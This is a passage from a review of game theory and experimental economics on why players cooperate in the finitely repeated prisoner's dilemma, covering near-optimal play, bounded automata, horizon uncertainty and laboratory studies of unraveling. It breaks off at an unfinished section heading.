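Roy Radner dropped a different assumption, that players always look for the best reply. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), firms choose how much to produce in each period, and each accepts a profit close to the highest it could have made. Economists call such an outcome an epsilon-equilibrium, where epsilon (ε) is the largest shortfall a player will tolerate. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, the firms can sustain a cartel for any length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every such equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

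In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates to the end with a conditional cooperator gives up g in total, or g/T per round in a match of T rounds. With g = 1, that is 0.1 per round over ten rounds and 0.01 over a hundred. A player who earns 1 per round from cooperation may not bother to gain another 0.01.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a lesson from Radner's later work (1986). A player who plans to defect only in the last round never earns more than (g + ℓ)/T per round less than her best reply would, whichever threshold her partner has chosen. With g = ℓ = 1 and ten rounds, waiting too long loses her at most 2 over the whole match. She can lose much more by defecting too early. Against a conditional cooperator, permanent defection earns her 2, when she could have earned 11. A player who is unsure when her partner will defect therefore does well to err on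 the late side.

Friedman and Oprea divided 60-second matches into different numbers of rounds while holding the total payoffs constant. Mutual cooperation was close to zero with two rounds, but with sixty it was close to the level they found when players could switch at any moment, where the median was around 90 percent in most versions of the game. The increase fits Radner's argument, since each round contributed a smaller part of the total payoff. But players in the sixty-round matches could also respond to a defection within a second, which gave a defector less time to profit from it.

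*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) points out that whether a shortfall is small depends on when the player measures it. Before the match, a possible gain of 1 in the hundredth round looks negligible next to a hundred rounds of earnings. In the hundredth round, the gain is still 1, but only one round of earnings is left. If players judge each choice when they make it, and their tolerance is smaller than the last-round gain, defection in every round is again the only equilibrium.

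Radner also considered a measure that averages over the remaining rounds. Under this measure, a player with a tolerance of 0.1 and g = 1 will pass up the gain from defecting only if at least ten rounds remain, counting the current one. Two such players can cooperate through round 91 of a hundred-round match, but only in the first round of a ten-round match. The number of defecting rounds at the end depends on g/ε, not on the length of the match.

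Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, found that the size of the tolerance can matter little in smooth games, in which small changes in what the players do lead to small changes in their payoffs. In these games, even a tiny tolerance can support full cooperation until very near the end, and a larger one hardly changes behavior.

These theories do not explain why players would accept less than they could earn. A player who has already worked out that defecting in round 10 earns more needs no further effort to defect. Accepting less is easier to understand when finding the best reply takes time or attention.

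### Machines that cannot count to the end

Even a short match has an enormous number of possible strategies. A complete strategy for ten rounds must specify a move after each of 349,525 possible histories. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of possible strategies for a hundred rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) considers only strategies that a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, could carry out. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting forever. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten states because it must keep track of the round.

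Suppose g = 1 and each player's machine can have at most nine states. Against grim trigger, such a machine can delay its first defection until round 9 but not until round 10. Defecting in round 9 earns 8 + 2 = 10, the same as cooperating throughout, so neither player can gain by abandoning grim trigger, and both cooperate in all ten rounds. Both players maximize their payoffs and know everything about the game, but they have no strategy available that defects only in round 10.

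Neyman's theorem also covers machines that are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the match is long enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, where T is the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 3, for example, each machine may have as many as T^3 states. The players randomize in this equilibrium and, roughly, make each other keep track of an unpredictable series of moves, which uses up the states they would otherwise need for counting. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to cases in which only one of the two machines has such a limit.

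Neyman shows that the limit has no effect if the number of states in both machines grows exponentially with the length of the match. Both players then defect throughout, as in the ordinary game. A machine needs roughly that many states to record every move its partner has made, because the number of possible records doubles with each round. Cooperation of this kind therefore requires at least one player who cannot keep a full record of the match.

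That explanation is weak for a ten-round game between people, who can easily count to ten. It is more plausible for long interactions in which a player has many other things to remember.

### Doubt about the last round

Players who can count perfectly may still be unsure what their partners know about the end date. In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), Neyman shows that even a little of this doubt can allow cooperation in equilibrium. Both players always know the number of rounds, T, to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for εT layers. In a match of a thousand rounds with ε = 0.01, the players would share ten layers of exact knowledge 99 percent of the time. That is too few for backward induction to rule out cooperation, because it needs another layer for each additional round.

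*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners on a joint project. Each privately knows when she will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one goes. If their leaving dates are unrelated, a partner with two periods left still has a reason to work in the first, because her colleague probably expects to stay longer and will work in the next period if she works now. She then shirks in her last period while the colleague works. With g = ℓ = 1, this is an equilibrium if the partnership has at least a one-half chance of continuing for another period.

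Cooperation is harder to sustain if both partners may be leaving for the same reason, such as the end of a large contract. Let α be the probability that they leave on the same date. With g = ℓ = 1, the simple strategy of working until one's last period fails once α reaches one third, because a partner who is about to leave then thinks it too likely that her colleague is about to shirk as well.

Salmi nonetheless finds an equilibrium with long cooperation for almost any α below 1. As a partner's date approaches, she begins to shirk at random. If her colleague keeps working, he is more likely to be leaving later, so she has reason to keep working a little longer. Average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as the expected length of the match grows. Cooperation ends in a similar way in the model of Kreps and colleagues, but in Salmi's model each partner believes the other is selfish and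 rational.

The result may also apply to an experiment in which everyone hears that the match has ten rounds. A subject may still wonder whether her partner was paying attention, and Salmi argues that this is much the same situation. In her model, defection starts earlier when the players are more likely to have the same information. She relates this to the finding that experienced subjects defect earlier, because a partner who has played several matches has probably noticed when they end.

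### Why short foresight might survive

A player who doesn't think about the end until it is near will not defect long before it. But a player who looks one step further ahead than their partner usually gets a higher payoff, so we might expect imitation or natural selection to replace such short-sighted players with ones who look further and further ahead, until they defect from the start.

*Three Steps Ahead* (Heller, 2014) describes a case in which this race stops early. The number of rounds is random and usually large. A player with foresight k learns which round will be the last when k rounds remain after the current one, and she sometimes also learns how far ahead her partner can look. If the chance of learning her partner's foresight is neither too small nor too large, a population in which some players look one step ahead and the others three is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no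 small group of players with a different strategy can spread.

All these players defect in the last round, and those who look three steps ahead also defect in the round before. This hurts a partner who looks only one step ahead, because he is still cooperating in that round. But a player who can see that her partner is short-sighted knows he will cooperate until the last round, so she can safely cooperate with him for one round longer than she would with a partner like herself. His gain from that extra round can make up for his loss when she defects.

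Being short-sighted has too little advantage if players can rarely observe each other's foresight, and if they nearly always can, they compete to defect earlier. The model also has many other stable populations, including some in which players repeat a cycle of cooperation and defection. Heller shows that if g and ℓ, which are equal in his model, are below one half, the mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only stable population that cooperates while the end is far off.

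Heller points out that in the model of Kreps and colleagues, a player committed to tit for tat earns less than a selfish one. The same is true of the conditional cooperators in the ten-round example, who average 8.1 while selfish players average 8.6. If people copied whoever earned most, such cooperators should become rarer, and defection should then start earlier again. In Heller's model, by contrast, short-sighted players earn as much as anyone else, so they can last. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, uses an evolutionary model to try to derive the uncertainty about tit-for-tat players that the earlier theory assumed.

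Simulations suggest that cooperation may disappear slowly. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that a population could stay close to partial cooperation for a long time before defectors eventually drove cooperation out. Cooperation had done better in Robert Axelrod's simulation, but Nachbar attributed this to Axelrod's limited set of strategies, which removed permanent defection as an equilibrium.

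Evolution may also favor players who are too optimistic. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, modeled a centipede game in which the pot doubles at every step. Some players always stop at the first opportunity, which is the backward induction strategy. Others aim for their own highest payoff without considering what the partner will do. The rest reason through a limited number of steps and sometimes make a mistake at a step. Their mistakes can be random or biased toward stopping later or earlier than the best reply.

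The outcome depends on how often players make mistakes, which Saponara and colleagues estimated from two sets of centipede experiments. With the higher error rate, about 0.19, players with a bias toward stopping later took over the whole population when selection was strong, and they reasoned only one step deep. With the lower rate, about 0.06, these late stoppers made up more than 60 percent of the population, and the most common depth of reasoning was two steps. Players who always stopped immediately never took over. Deeper reasoners did worse, even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty, because each additional step compounded their errors.

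This last result depends on players making reasoning errors. In an earlier model by Rand and Nowak without such errors, immediate stopping won under strong selection. The doubling pot also matters, because it makes later steps far more valuable than earlier ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each round is worth the same, so a player gains much less by cooperating in the hope that a partner will keep cooperating a little longer.

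### Length, stakes and experience

The table lists the conditions under which each theory predicts defection more rounds before the end. "Higher stakes" here means multiplying all payoffs by the same number, which leaves g and ℓ unchanged.

| Explanation | Longer match | Higher stakes | More experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible conditional cooperators | No | No | Yes, if players meet fewer of them than they expected |
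| Near-optimal play | No | Yes, if the tolerance is a fixed sum of money | Yes, if practice makes players harder to satisfy |
| Machines with few states | No | No, unless players can pay for more states | Yes, if players get better at keeping count |
| Doubt about the last round | No | No | Yes, as players become surer of what their partners know |
| Limited foresight | No | No, unless longer foresight is costly | Only until the mixture of players settles |
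| Positively biased reasoning | No, defection comes later | No, defection comes later | No |

None of the theories predicts that a longer match makes players defect further from the end, but they differ on whether the last defections disappear. In theories based on conditional cooperators, doubt about the last round, or limited foresight, selfish players still defect at the end of a very long match, but those rounds are a smaller share of the match. In theories based on a tolerance measured over the whole match, or on machines that cannot count far enough, a long match can end without any defection.

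Raising g is a poor way to tell the theories apart because, as Friedman and Oprea note, the model of Kreps and colleagues and most other models with some noise or missing information all predict less cooperation when the temptation rises. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor is more informative. If each unit is worth ten cents, cooperating in the last round with g = 1 costs a player ten cents, which she may not mind. If each unit is worth a hundred dollars, a player with a fixed tolerance of a dollar will defect, even though the balance in the ten-round example is unchanged. In the model of positively biased reasoning, players copy each other according to differences in payoff, so higher stakes should act like stronger selection, which favors the optimists.

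The effect of experience depends on why some players cooperate to the end. If they have not yet noticed that defecting in the last round earns more points, they will learn, the share of conditional cooperators will shrink, and selfish players will start defecting earlier. In the ten-round example, unraveling stops around round 8 when that share is 40 percent, but can continue to about round 3 when it is 20 percent. If conditional cooperators instead understand the payoffs and accept losing half a point per match because they do not want to cheat a cooperative partner, experience gives them no reason to change, and the selfish players who meet them will keep waiting until the last few rounds to defect.

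## Laboratory prisoner's dilemmas: when cooperation breaks down

The hundred-round trial that Flood and Dresher ran at RAND in January 1950 ended the way many later experiments would. One player was the economist Armen Alchian and the other was a mathematician, according to a story that Econlib (2013) reprinted. They played for pennies and could communicate only through their moves.

The payoffs, which Roth (1993) gives in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, favored the second player. In each round, mutual cooperation earned the first player half a cent and the second player one cent, while mutual defection earned the first player nothing and the second player half a cent. Over a hundred rounds, constant defection would have earned them $0 and $0.50, and constant cooperation $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65.

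Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* follows the game move by move. The first player cooperated 68 times and the second 78 times. Together with their earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. The first player at first expected mutual defection, and it took about ten rounds before both were cooperating. He still defected occasionally because he resented earning less, and his partner, who called him a "stinker" in the written log, defected in response. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. The first player, who had worried in his notes that his partner might make a final defection before he did, defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

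Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested that people who play the same game many times start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. Nash thought that two players facing a hundred rounds should behave much as if the game had no fixed end, apart from "a little flurry of aggressiveness" in the last rounds. But one pair playing one match could not show whether the flurry would start sooner if they played another.

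### Twenty-five matches in a row

Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 subjects play 25 matches of ten rounds each, with a new partner every time. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel review the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the typical match, both players cooperated for several rounds until one defected, and both then defected to the end. This pattern accounted for 18 percent of play in the first five matches and 96 percent in the last five.

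After taking a dozen matches to learn to cooperate, subjects began planning to defect earlier. In match 13, they intended to defect for the first time in round 9.2 on average. By match 25 the average was 7.4, a shift of about one round every seven matches, which looks like slow unraveling.

The figures are partly inferred, because when one player defects first, nobody observes when the other would have done so. Selten and Stoecker inferred this from the subjects' written comments and from what the subjects expected their partners to do, but they could do so for only some subjects, and not the same ones in every match. Embrey and colleagues point out that the average could therefore have fallen partly because the sample changed. Selten and Stoecker thought unraveling might slow down and leave some cooperation in place, and they did not claim it would reach round 1.

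Other experimenters then reported the opposite trend. In ten-round matches run by Andreoni and Miller (1993), the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first match to round 5.5 in the twentieth as players gained experience.

### How practice hides unraveling

Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five experiments, with 340 subjects in all, to find out why the results conflicted. The matches had two, four, eight or ten rounds, and this difference in length explained much of the conflict. As subjects gained experience, the average cooperation rate fell in matches of two or four rounds and rose in matches of ten. In matches of eight rounds, it rose when the gain from defecting was small and otherwise hardly changed.

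The average cooperation rate combines two opposite changes. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth with ten-round matches, cooperation rose from 61 to 93 percent in round 1 and fell from 22 to 7 percent in round 10 as subjects learned over 20 matches.

Most beginners do not play threshold strategies. They may defect in round 2, cooperate again in round 4, and defect again in round 5. In the first match of every reanalyzed experiment with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the subjects made moves that fit any threshold strategy. By the last match, more than three quarters did in every treatment except one, in which subjects had played only two matches.

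This kind of learning can hide unraveling. Suppose, for example, that in early eight-round matches, 40 percent of pairs break down in round 1 because a player is confused or experimenting, and the other 60 percent in round 8. The average first defection comes in round 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2. After some practice, only 10 percent of pairs break down in round 1, but the others now break down in round 7. The average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4, more than a round later, even though pairs that get past round 1 now stop cooperating a round sooner.

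Embrey and colleagues therefore also looked at the last round in which each player cooperated. Someone with a threshold strategy never cooperates again after the first defection, so the first defection always comes one round after the last cooperation. For beginners the two can be far apart. In the treatment with the most cooperation in their new experiment, described next, first defections moved later over the early matches while last cooperation moved earlier, until the two nearly met. A researcher who tracked only one of these measures would have reported either that subjects were learning to cooperate or that cooperation was unraveling, depending on the measure.

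### How much trust cooperation requires

The older experiments could not show why people cooperate more in longer matches. A longer match takes more steps to solve by backward induction, so players may find it harder to see that they should defect. But it also offers more rounds of mutual cooperation to a player who risks cooperating first, and that risk does not grow with the length of the match, because a conditional cooperator who meets a defector loses ℓ only once, in round 1.

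Embrey and colleagues adapted a measure of this trade-off from research on matches without a fixed end. Suppose a player chooses between only two plans, conditional cooperation and permanent defection, and thinks her partner has chosen one of them. Let p be the chance that he is a conditional cooperator and H the number of rounds.

If she cooperates, she earns H with a conditional cooperator and −ℓ with a defector, for an average of pH − (1 − p)ℓ. If she defects, she earns 1 + g in the first round with a conditional cooperator and nothing otherwise, for an average of p(1 + g). The two plans are equally good when

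pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g),

which gives

p = ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

This number is the lowest chance of meeting a conditional cooperator at which cooperation is worth trying. Embrey and colleagues call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, but a simpler name is required trust. It rises with g and ℓ and falls as the match gets longer.

The new experiment had four treatments, combining two sets of payoffs with two match lengths. Each treatment had three sessions, and 212 New York University undergraduates took part in all. They played 20 matches in the first session of each treatment and 30 in the others, with a randomly chosen partner for each match. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points per round and mutual defection 39. In the easy game, defecting on a cooperator paid 63 and left the partner with 22. In the difficult game, it paid 87 and left the partner with 5.

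After rescaling, the easy game has g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42, and the difficult game has g = 3 and ℓ = 2.83. (One passage in the June 2017 version of the paper lists g as 2.5 for the difficult game, but the payoffs give 3.) For four rounds of the easy game, required trust is 1.42 / (3 + 1.42 − 1), or about 0.41. For eight rounds of the difficult game, it is 2.83 / (7 + 2.83 − 3), also about 0.41. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs to make required trust match in these two treatments.

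The table shows cooperation rates in matches 1 to 15 and then in matches 16 to 30.

| Treatment | Required trust | Round 1 | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 60% → 55% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 28% → 21% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 35% → 33% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1 | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 15% → 9% |

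In the first 15 matches, round-one cooperation was 49.3 percent in eight rounds of the difficult game and 49.0 percent in four rounds of the easy game, which required the same trust. If people cooperated in long matches mainly because they could not think through so many steps, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. When the payoffs stayed the same and only the length changed, round-one cooperation in the first 15 matches was 20 to 31 percentage points higher in the longer match.

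The older data fit this explanation too. In a regression on the five earlier experiments, each additional round in a match raised the chance of cooperating in round 1 by about 3 percentage points. When Embrey and colleagues added required trust, the effect of length shrank to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. But long matches in those experiments nearly always had low required trust, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the new experiment is the better test.

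The result is weaker for experienced players. In matches 16 to 30, round-one cooperation was 12 percentage points higher in the difficult eight-round treatment than in the easy four-round one. Embrey and colleagues tested this difference in three ways and found p-values between 0.12 and 0.26. The difference may be due to chance, but with three sessions per treatment, the tests could easily miss a real difference of that size. The comparison also covers only the decision to start cooperating. People who weigh trust against risk in round 1 may still fail to think far ahead when they choose which round to stop in.

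Required trust is a rough measure in another respect. In four rounds of the difficult game it equals 1, because a player who is certain of meeting a conditional cooperator earns 4 by cooperating throughout and also 4 by defecting throughout. Nobody should then cooperate, yet 29 percent did so in round 1 of the early matches. Some of them were probably confused, but the formula also leaves out the most profitable plan against a conditional cooperator, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This plan earns H + g with such a partner, and it beats permanent defection when p is above

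ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ).

The same expression gives the 10 percent threshold for the ten-round example in the previous section. The threshold for four rounds of the difficult game is 0.49, which makes the cooperators there less puzzling. The thresholds for the two matched treatments are no longer exactly equal, but they remain close, at 0.32 for the easy game and 0.29 for the difficult one.

### Defection spreads backward from the last round

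Cooperation lasted longest in the eight-round version of the easy game, where Embrey and colleagues could track how play in the last rounds changed over the experiment. Cooperation in round 8 fell almost from the start. In round 7 it rose briefly and then fell, and in round 6 it rose further and for longer before it began to fall. Cooperation in each round started to fall once it was low in the following round, which is the order that backward induction predicts.

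Among pairs that cooperated in round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier every ten matches. At that rate, 30 matches are far too few for defection to reach round 1. Round-one cooperation was still close to 90 percent at the end of the sessions.

The average cooperation rate in this treatment was 48 percent in the first match, 61 percent in the eighth and 52 percent in the thirtieth. If the experiment had ended after eight matches, it would have shown only the rise, and several older experiments stopped at about that point.

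Cooperation unraveled slowly partly because students had little to gain by defecting earlier. Embrey and colleagues estimated what each strategy would have earned against the students in the experiment. In the easy eight-round treatment, the best plan was to defect from round 7 or 8 in the first match and from round 5 or 6 by the thirtieth. Many students who chose a later round lost very little. A point was worth 0.3 cents in most sessions, so even a successful defection in the last round brought in less than 4 cents. In the difficult eight-round treatment, defecting in every round was the most profitable plan from the first match to the last.

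### Extending the experiment to a thousand matches

To see where the process would end, Embrey and colleagues modeled how each student learned. A simulated player starts with a guess about how common various strategies are among her partners. These strategies are all the threshold strategies, tit for tat, and a suspicious version of tit for tat that defects in the first round. After each match, she gives more weight to whichever strategy best fits what her partner did, and may discount what she saw in earlier matches. She then chooses a strategy for the next match, usually one she expects to pay well. She sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out, but these generally become rarer with practice.

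Embrey and colleagues fitted the model to each student separately, drew random groups of 14 from them, and simulated 100,000 sessions for each treatment. In three of the treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. It lasted much longer in the eight-round easy game. After 1,000 matches, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in round 1, but only 20 percent did in round 4, 9 percent in round 5 and 1 percent in round 8. The rates in most rounds were still falling. Embrey and colleagues say the decline might eventually stop, but it did not stop in the simulations.

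The payoffs mattered more than the particular students. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round treatment played the difficult game, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches. But when Embrey and colleagues repeated the easy-game simulation without the most cooperative 20 percent of students, and then without the most cooperative 40 percent, cooperation declined only somewhat faster. If the simulations are right, a minority of committed cooperators cannot do much to stop unraveling.

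### Four hundred matches in a month

Mao and colleagues (2017) tested this with people instead of simulations. In August 2015 they recruited 113 residents of the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants played 20 ten-round matches a day on 20 consecutive weekdays, always with a random, anonymous partner. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, so g and ℓ were both 1. Ninety-four finished, each playing an average of 375 matches and earning about $107.

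The first week looked like the earlier experiments. Players who had defected early in a match mostly stopped doing so, and almost everyone settled on a threshold strategy. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 then fell daily, and players first defected earlier in the match.

The decline nearly stopped after about a week. Mao and colleagues compared the distribution of first defections on each day with that of the next day, and found significant changes until about day 7 and none after that. This method can miss a slow drift, but the share of matches in which nobody defected also remained stable, at 15 to 20 percent for the whole month.

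A match without any defection needs two conditional cooperators. If partners are random and 16 percent of matches have no defection, then 40 percent of players are conditional cooperators, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The individual records give a similar share, 38 percent. From day 7 on, in at least four out of five matches, 36 of the 94 players cooperated to the end unless their partner defected first. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. Most of the other 58 had started out the same way and then switched to defecting from round 10, 9, 8 or 7.

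In a survey after the last session, 38 players said that they had deliberately refused to defect first, even after seeing others exploit them, and 33 of those were among the 36 resilient cooperators. The resilient cooperators earned less than the other players on every day after the first. So their cooperation was not simply due to inexperience, as last-round cooperation might be after a single hour in a laboratory. Some spoke of fairness, guilt or the other person's earnings. Others thought cooperation was profitable in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason.

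One participant who did give in described starting out cooperative, being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then defecting, at first in round 10, later in round 9, and finally in round 8. On the first day, that person would have looked like a resilient cooperator, so an experiment with only one session would have counted too many resilient cooperators.

Mao and colleagues then simulated a population in which some players, the resilient cooperators, always cooperate conditionally, and the rest, the selfish players, learn which round is most profitable to start defecting in. With no resilient cooperators, defection spread all the way back to round 1. With 40 percent resilient cooperators, the selfish players settled mostly on defecting from round 9, with others choosing 8 or 10, and cooperation stayed steady for 4,000 matches. In the experiment, selfish players first defected in round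 8.2 on average. This is close to round 8, where unraveling should stop with 40 percent conditional cooperators, according to the calculation in the previous section.

The simulation also suggested a critical share of about 10 percent, below which cooperation unraveled all the way back to the start of the match. As the share rose above that threshold, selfish players cooperated for longer, and the increase was steepest just past the threshold.

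### Does unraveling stop?

The two simulations produced opposite results partly because their designers made opposite assumptions. Mao and colleagues programmed 40 percent of the players never to change, so selfish players always had someone worth cooperating with. Embrey and colleagues assumed that nearly every student chooses strategies for the money and revises her beliefs as she goes. Their model can represent a student who dislikes cheating a cooperative partner only as someone who has stubborn expectations, learns slowly or errs often. They made an exception for students who had almost never cooperated, and had them defect in every simulated match.

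Embrey and colleagues' method of finding the most cooperative students raises a similar problem. They simulated each student against a partner who always defects, and ranked the students by how often they still cooperated after 250 matches. The top-ranked students are therefore those who keep cooperating with a proven defector. But a resilient cooperator is someone who won't defect first against a cooperator, and many such people would sensibly give up on a partner who never cooperates. The small effect of removing the top 40 percent is therefore weak evidence about what resilient cooperators can do.

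However, the experiments also differed. If a share p of the students in the easy eight-round treatment had been resilient cooperators, p² of all pairs would have consisted of two such students, and those pairs would have cooperated in round 8. Since only 3 percent of choices in round 8 were cooperative in the later matches, p can have been at most about 17 percent. At that share, with g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42, the formula in the previous section predicts that unraveling stops only when about 12 rounds remain, and the match has eight. So even a model that includes resilient cooperators could have predicted that cooperation among these students would unravel nearly to the start.

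Mao and colleagues may have found so many more of them partly because their game was more favorable to cooperation, with a required trust of 0.11 instead of 0.19. Their participants had also volunteered for a month of daily sessions, and people who do that may be more patient or conscientious than students who come for an hour and a half. Attrition is an unlikely reason, because the 19 who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed.

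The daily breaks may also have helped. Between the last match of one day and the first match of the next, cooperation rose by about 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10, reversing part of the previous day's unraveling. Neither students in a single laboratory session nor the simulated players in the two models had such breaks.

Another possible reason is that the same people kept meeting. Mao and colleagues split their participants into groups of 56 and 57 and kept them separate for the month, so each person met every other member about seven times. Nobody could recognize a partner, but a player might have worried that defecting today would teach others to defect sooner, and that she would meet them again. The students in the laboratory sessions had less reason to worry about this, because their groups averaged about 18 people and any two students met fewer than two times on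 average in 30 matches.

If this worry had been the main restraint on defection, the restraint should have weakened as the month ran out. On day 20 the players had almost no future meetings to protect, but the pattern of first defections was not significantly different from the pattern on day 19. Most of the resilient cooperators therefore probably had some other motive.

The amount of experience matters too. The students played at most 30 matches, equivalent to a day and a half of the online experiment, when cooperation there was still unraveling. A learning model fitted to the first 30 online matches would probably have projected a continuing decline and missed the plateau that began about a hundred matches later. For a ten-round game with a small temptation, the observed plateau is better evidence than a projection from early matches. It is much weaker evidence about the difficult game,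 where a defector gains three times as much and a resilient cooperator loses nearly three times as much to each defector. Mao and colleagues expect the share of resilient cooperators to depend on the payoffs and the length of the match, and they left open whether cooperation would last in a population so large that nobody expects to meet the same person twice.

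## Experiments that separate norms from strategy

Cooperation nearly always falls in the last round of a match, for two possible reasons. Selfish players who had been imitating cooperators may stop because they no longer gain from it. Or conditional cooperators, who would willingly cooperate with a cooperator, may expect their partners to stop and defect to protect themselves. A group made up entirely of selfish imitators and a group made up entirely of conditional cooperators who distrust each other could both cooperate 80 percent of the time for nine rounds and 5 percent of the time in the tenth. An observer who saw only their moves could not tell which group was which.

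Some experimenters have therefore let one player in each pair see the other's move before choosing, so she does not have to guess. Others have changed whether players meet again, how likely the partner is to cooperate, or whether the partner is a person.

### Players who know which round is the last

In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) had 30 pairs at Tilburg University play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved before the other. After each round, the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing. Players chose without knowing whether the round was the last, so they submitted one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. The second mover submitted four choices, because she could also respond differently to each move the first mover might make. Both players then learned whether the game would continue and what the other had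 done in the case that applied.

A second mover's four choices show why she cooperates. If she returns cooperation only when more rounds will follow, her motive is strategic. If she also returns it in the last round, she must have a motive other than future earnings. Her expectations about the first mover's choice cannot explain this, because she takes that choice as given when she responds.

| Second mover's plan | Share |
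|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but defect in the last round | 33% |
| Return cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other plans | 13% |

The strategic plan accounted for 57 percent of the second movers' cooperative choices. The two plans in which players cooperated for other reasons, in the third and fourth rows, together accounted for 31 percent.

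The 6 percent in the table underestimates how many people a norm restrained. Some second movers with less common plans also returned cooperation in the last round, which brings the total to 21 percent of second movers. A stricter count includes only the 48 percent who returned cooperation while the game continued. About three in ten of them would still have done so in the last round, and the rest would have defected.

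These choices also test Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion. A second mover who returned cooperation in the last round gave up 11 points, while defecting would have put her 23 points ahead of her partner. According to the theory, she should therefore cooperate if her β is at least 11/23, or about 0.48. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6, but that is nearly twice the share that cooperated. In a control treatment where players learned before each round whether it was the last, 27 percent cooperated, still well below 40 percent.

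Cooperation fell by 32.9 percentage points between continuing rounds and last rounds. Reuben and Suetens attribute 13.6 points to second movers who had been cooperating strategically and less than one point to second movers who were reacting to more defection. More than half of the drop, 18.6 points, came from first movers who expected second movers to defect. They were right, since only about one in five second movers would have returned their cooperation. Their defection doesn't reveal whether they were selfish themselves, because a fair-minded first mover would also defect at those odds.

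The game also gave selfish players an unusually good reason to imitate cooperators. With these payoffs, two selfish players could have sustained cooperation without norms if the chance of continuing had been 61 percent instead of 60. Because the game was so close to this threshold, Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, only 2.8 percent of first movers had to follow norms to make imitation worthwhile. In practice, imitation would have earned 48.0 points on average, about the same as the 48.1 for constant defection. Each pair played only one match, with fewer than three rounds on average, so players had little time to learn what worked.

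### Favors that nobody can return

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different game. In every round, a computer proposed a payoff for each of two players. The payoffs always added up to zero or more, but one could be negative. If either player rejected the proposal, both got nothing. Approving a loss was therefore a favor to the partner, who might later accept a loss in return.

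In a 2011 working paper, Cabral and colleagues ran the game with 132 New York University students, who played ten matches each. A match lasted at least six rounds and then had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. Some students met a new partner in every match and were told when they reached the last round. They approved 19.1 percent of losses in the round before the last and 11.2 percent in the last. Students who also changed partners but did not know which round was the last showed no such drop, approving 14.1 percent in the round before the last and 15.9 percent in the last.

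The announcement also made students more generous earlier in the match. Those who knew the last round would be announced approved 19.4 percent of losses before it, compared with 15.4 percent among those who knew it would not be. We would expect this if students do favors to get favors back, because a student who has not yet heard an announcement can be sure that her partner will have another chance to repay her. When the same two students stayed together for all ten matches, they approved almost the same share of losses in the announced last round of a match (24.1 percent) as before it (24.8 percent), since they were about to start another match.

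Still, the approval rate in an announced last round with a temporary partner was nearly 60% of the rate in the round before, even though favors could no longer be rewarded. These favors were usually small. The average student in this treatment accepted losses of up to about 12.5 points, worth seven or eight cents.

Cabral and colleagues classify 74 percent of students as strictly selfish, 19 percent as having some concern for the partner's payoff and about 4 percent as responding to the partner's past kindness. The method probably overstates selfishness, because it counts a student as selfish if her own payoff predicts her decisions and her partner's payoff doesn't improve the prediction. A student who accepted any loss under ten cents out of courtesy, without checking how much her partner would gain, would be classified as selfish. Kindness may also have affected decisions too gradually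 for the regressions to detect. Among students with a permanent partner, those whose partner had been kinder in the first five matches tended to accept larger losses in the last five.

### Single rounds with strangers

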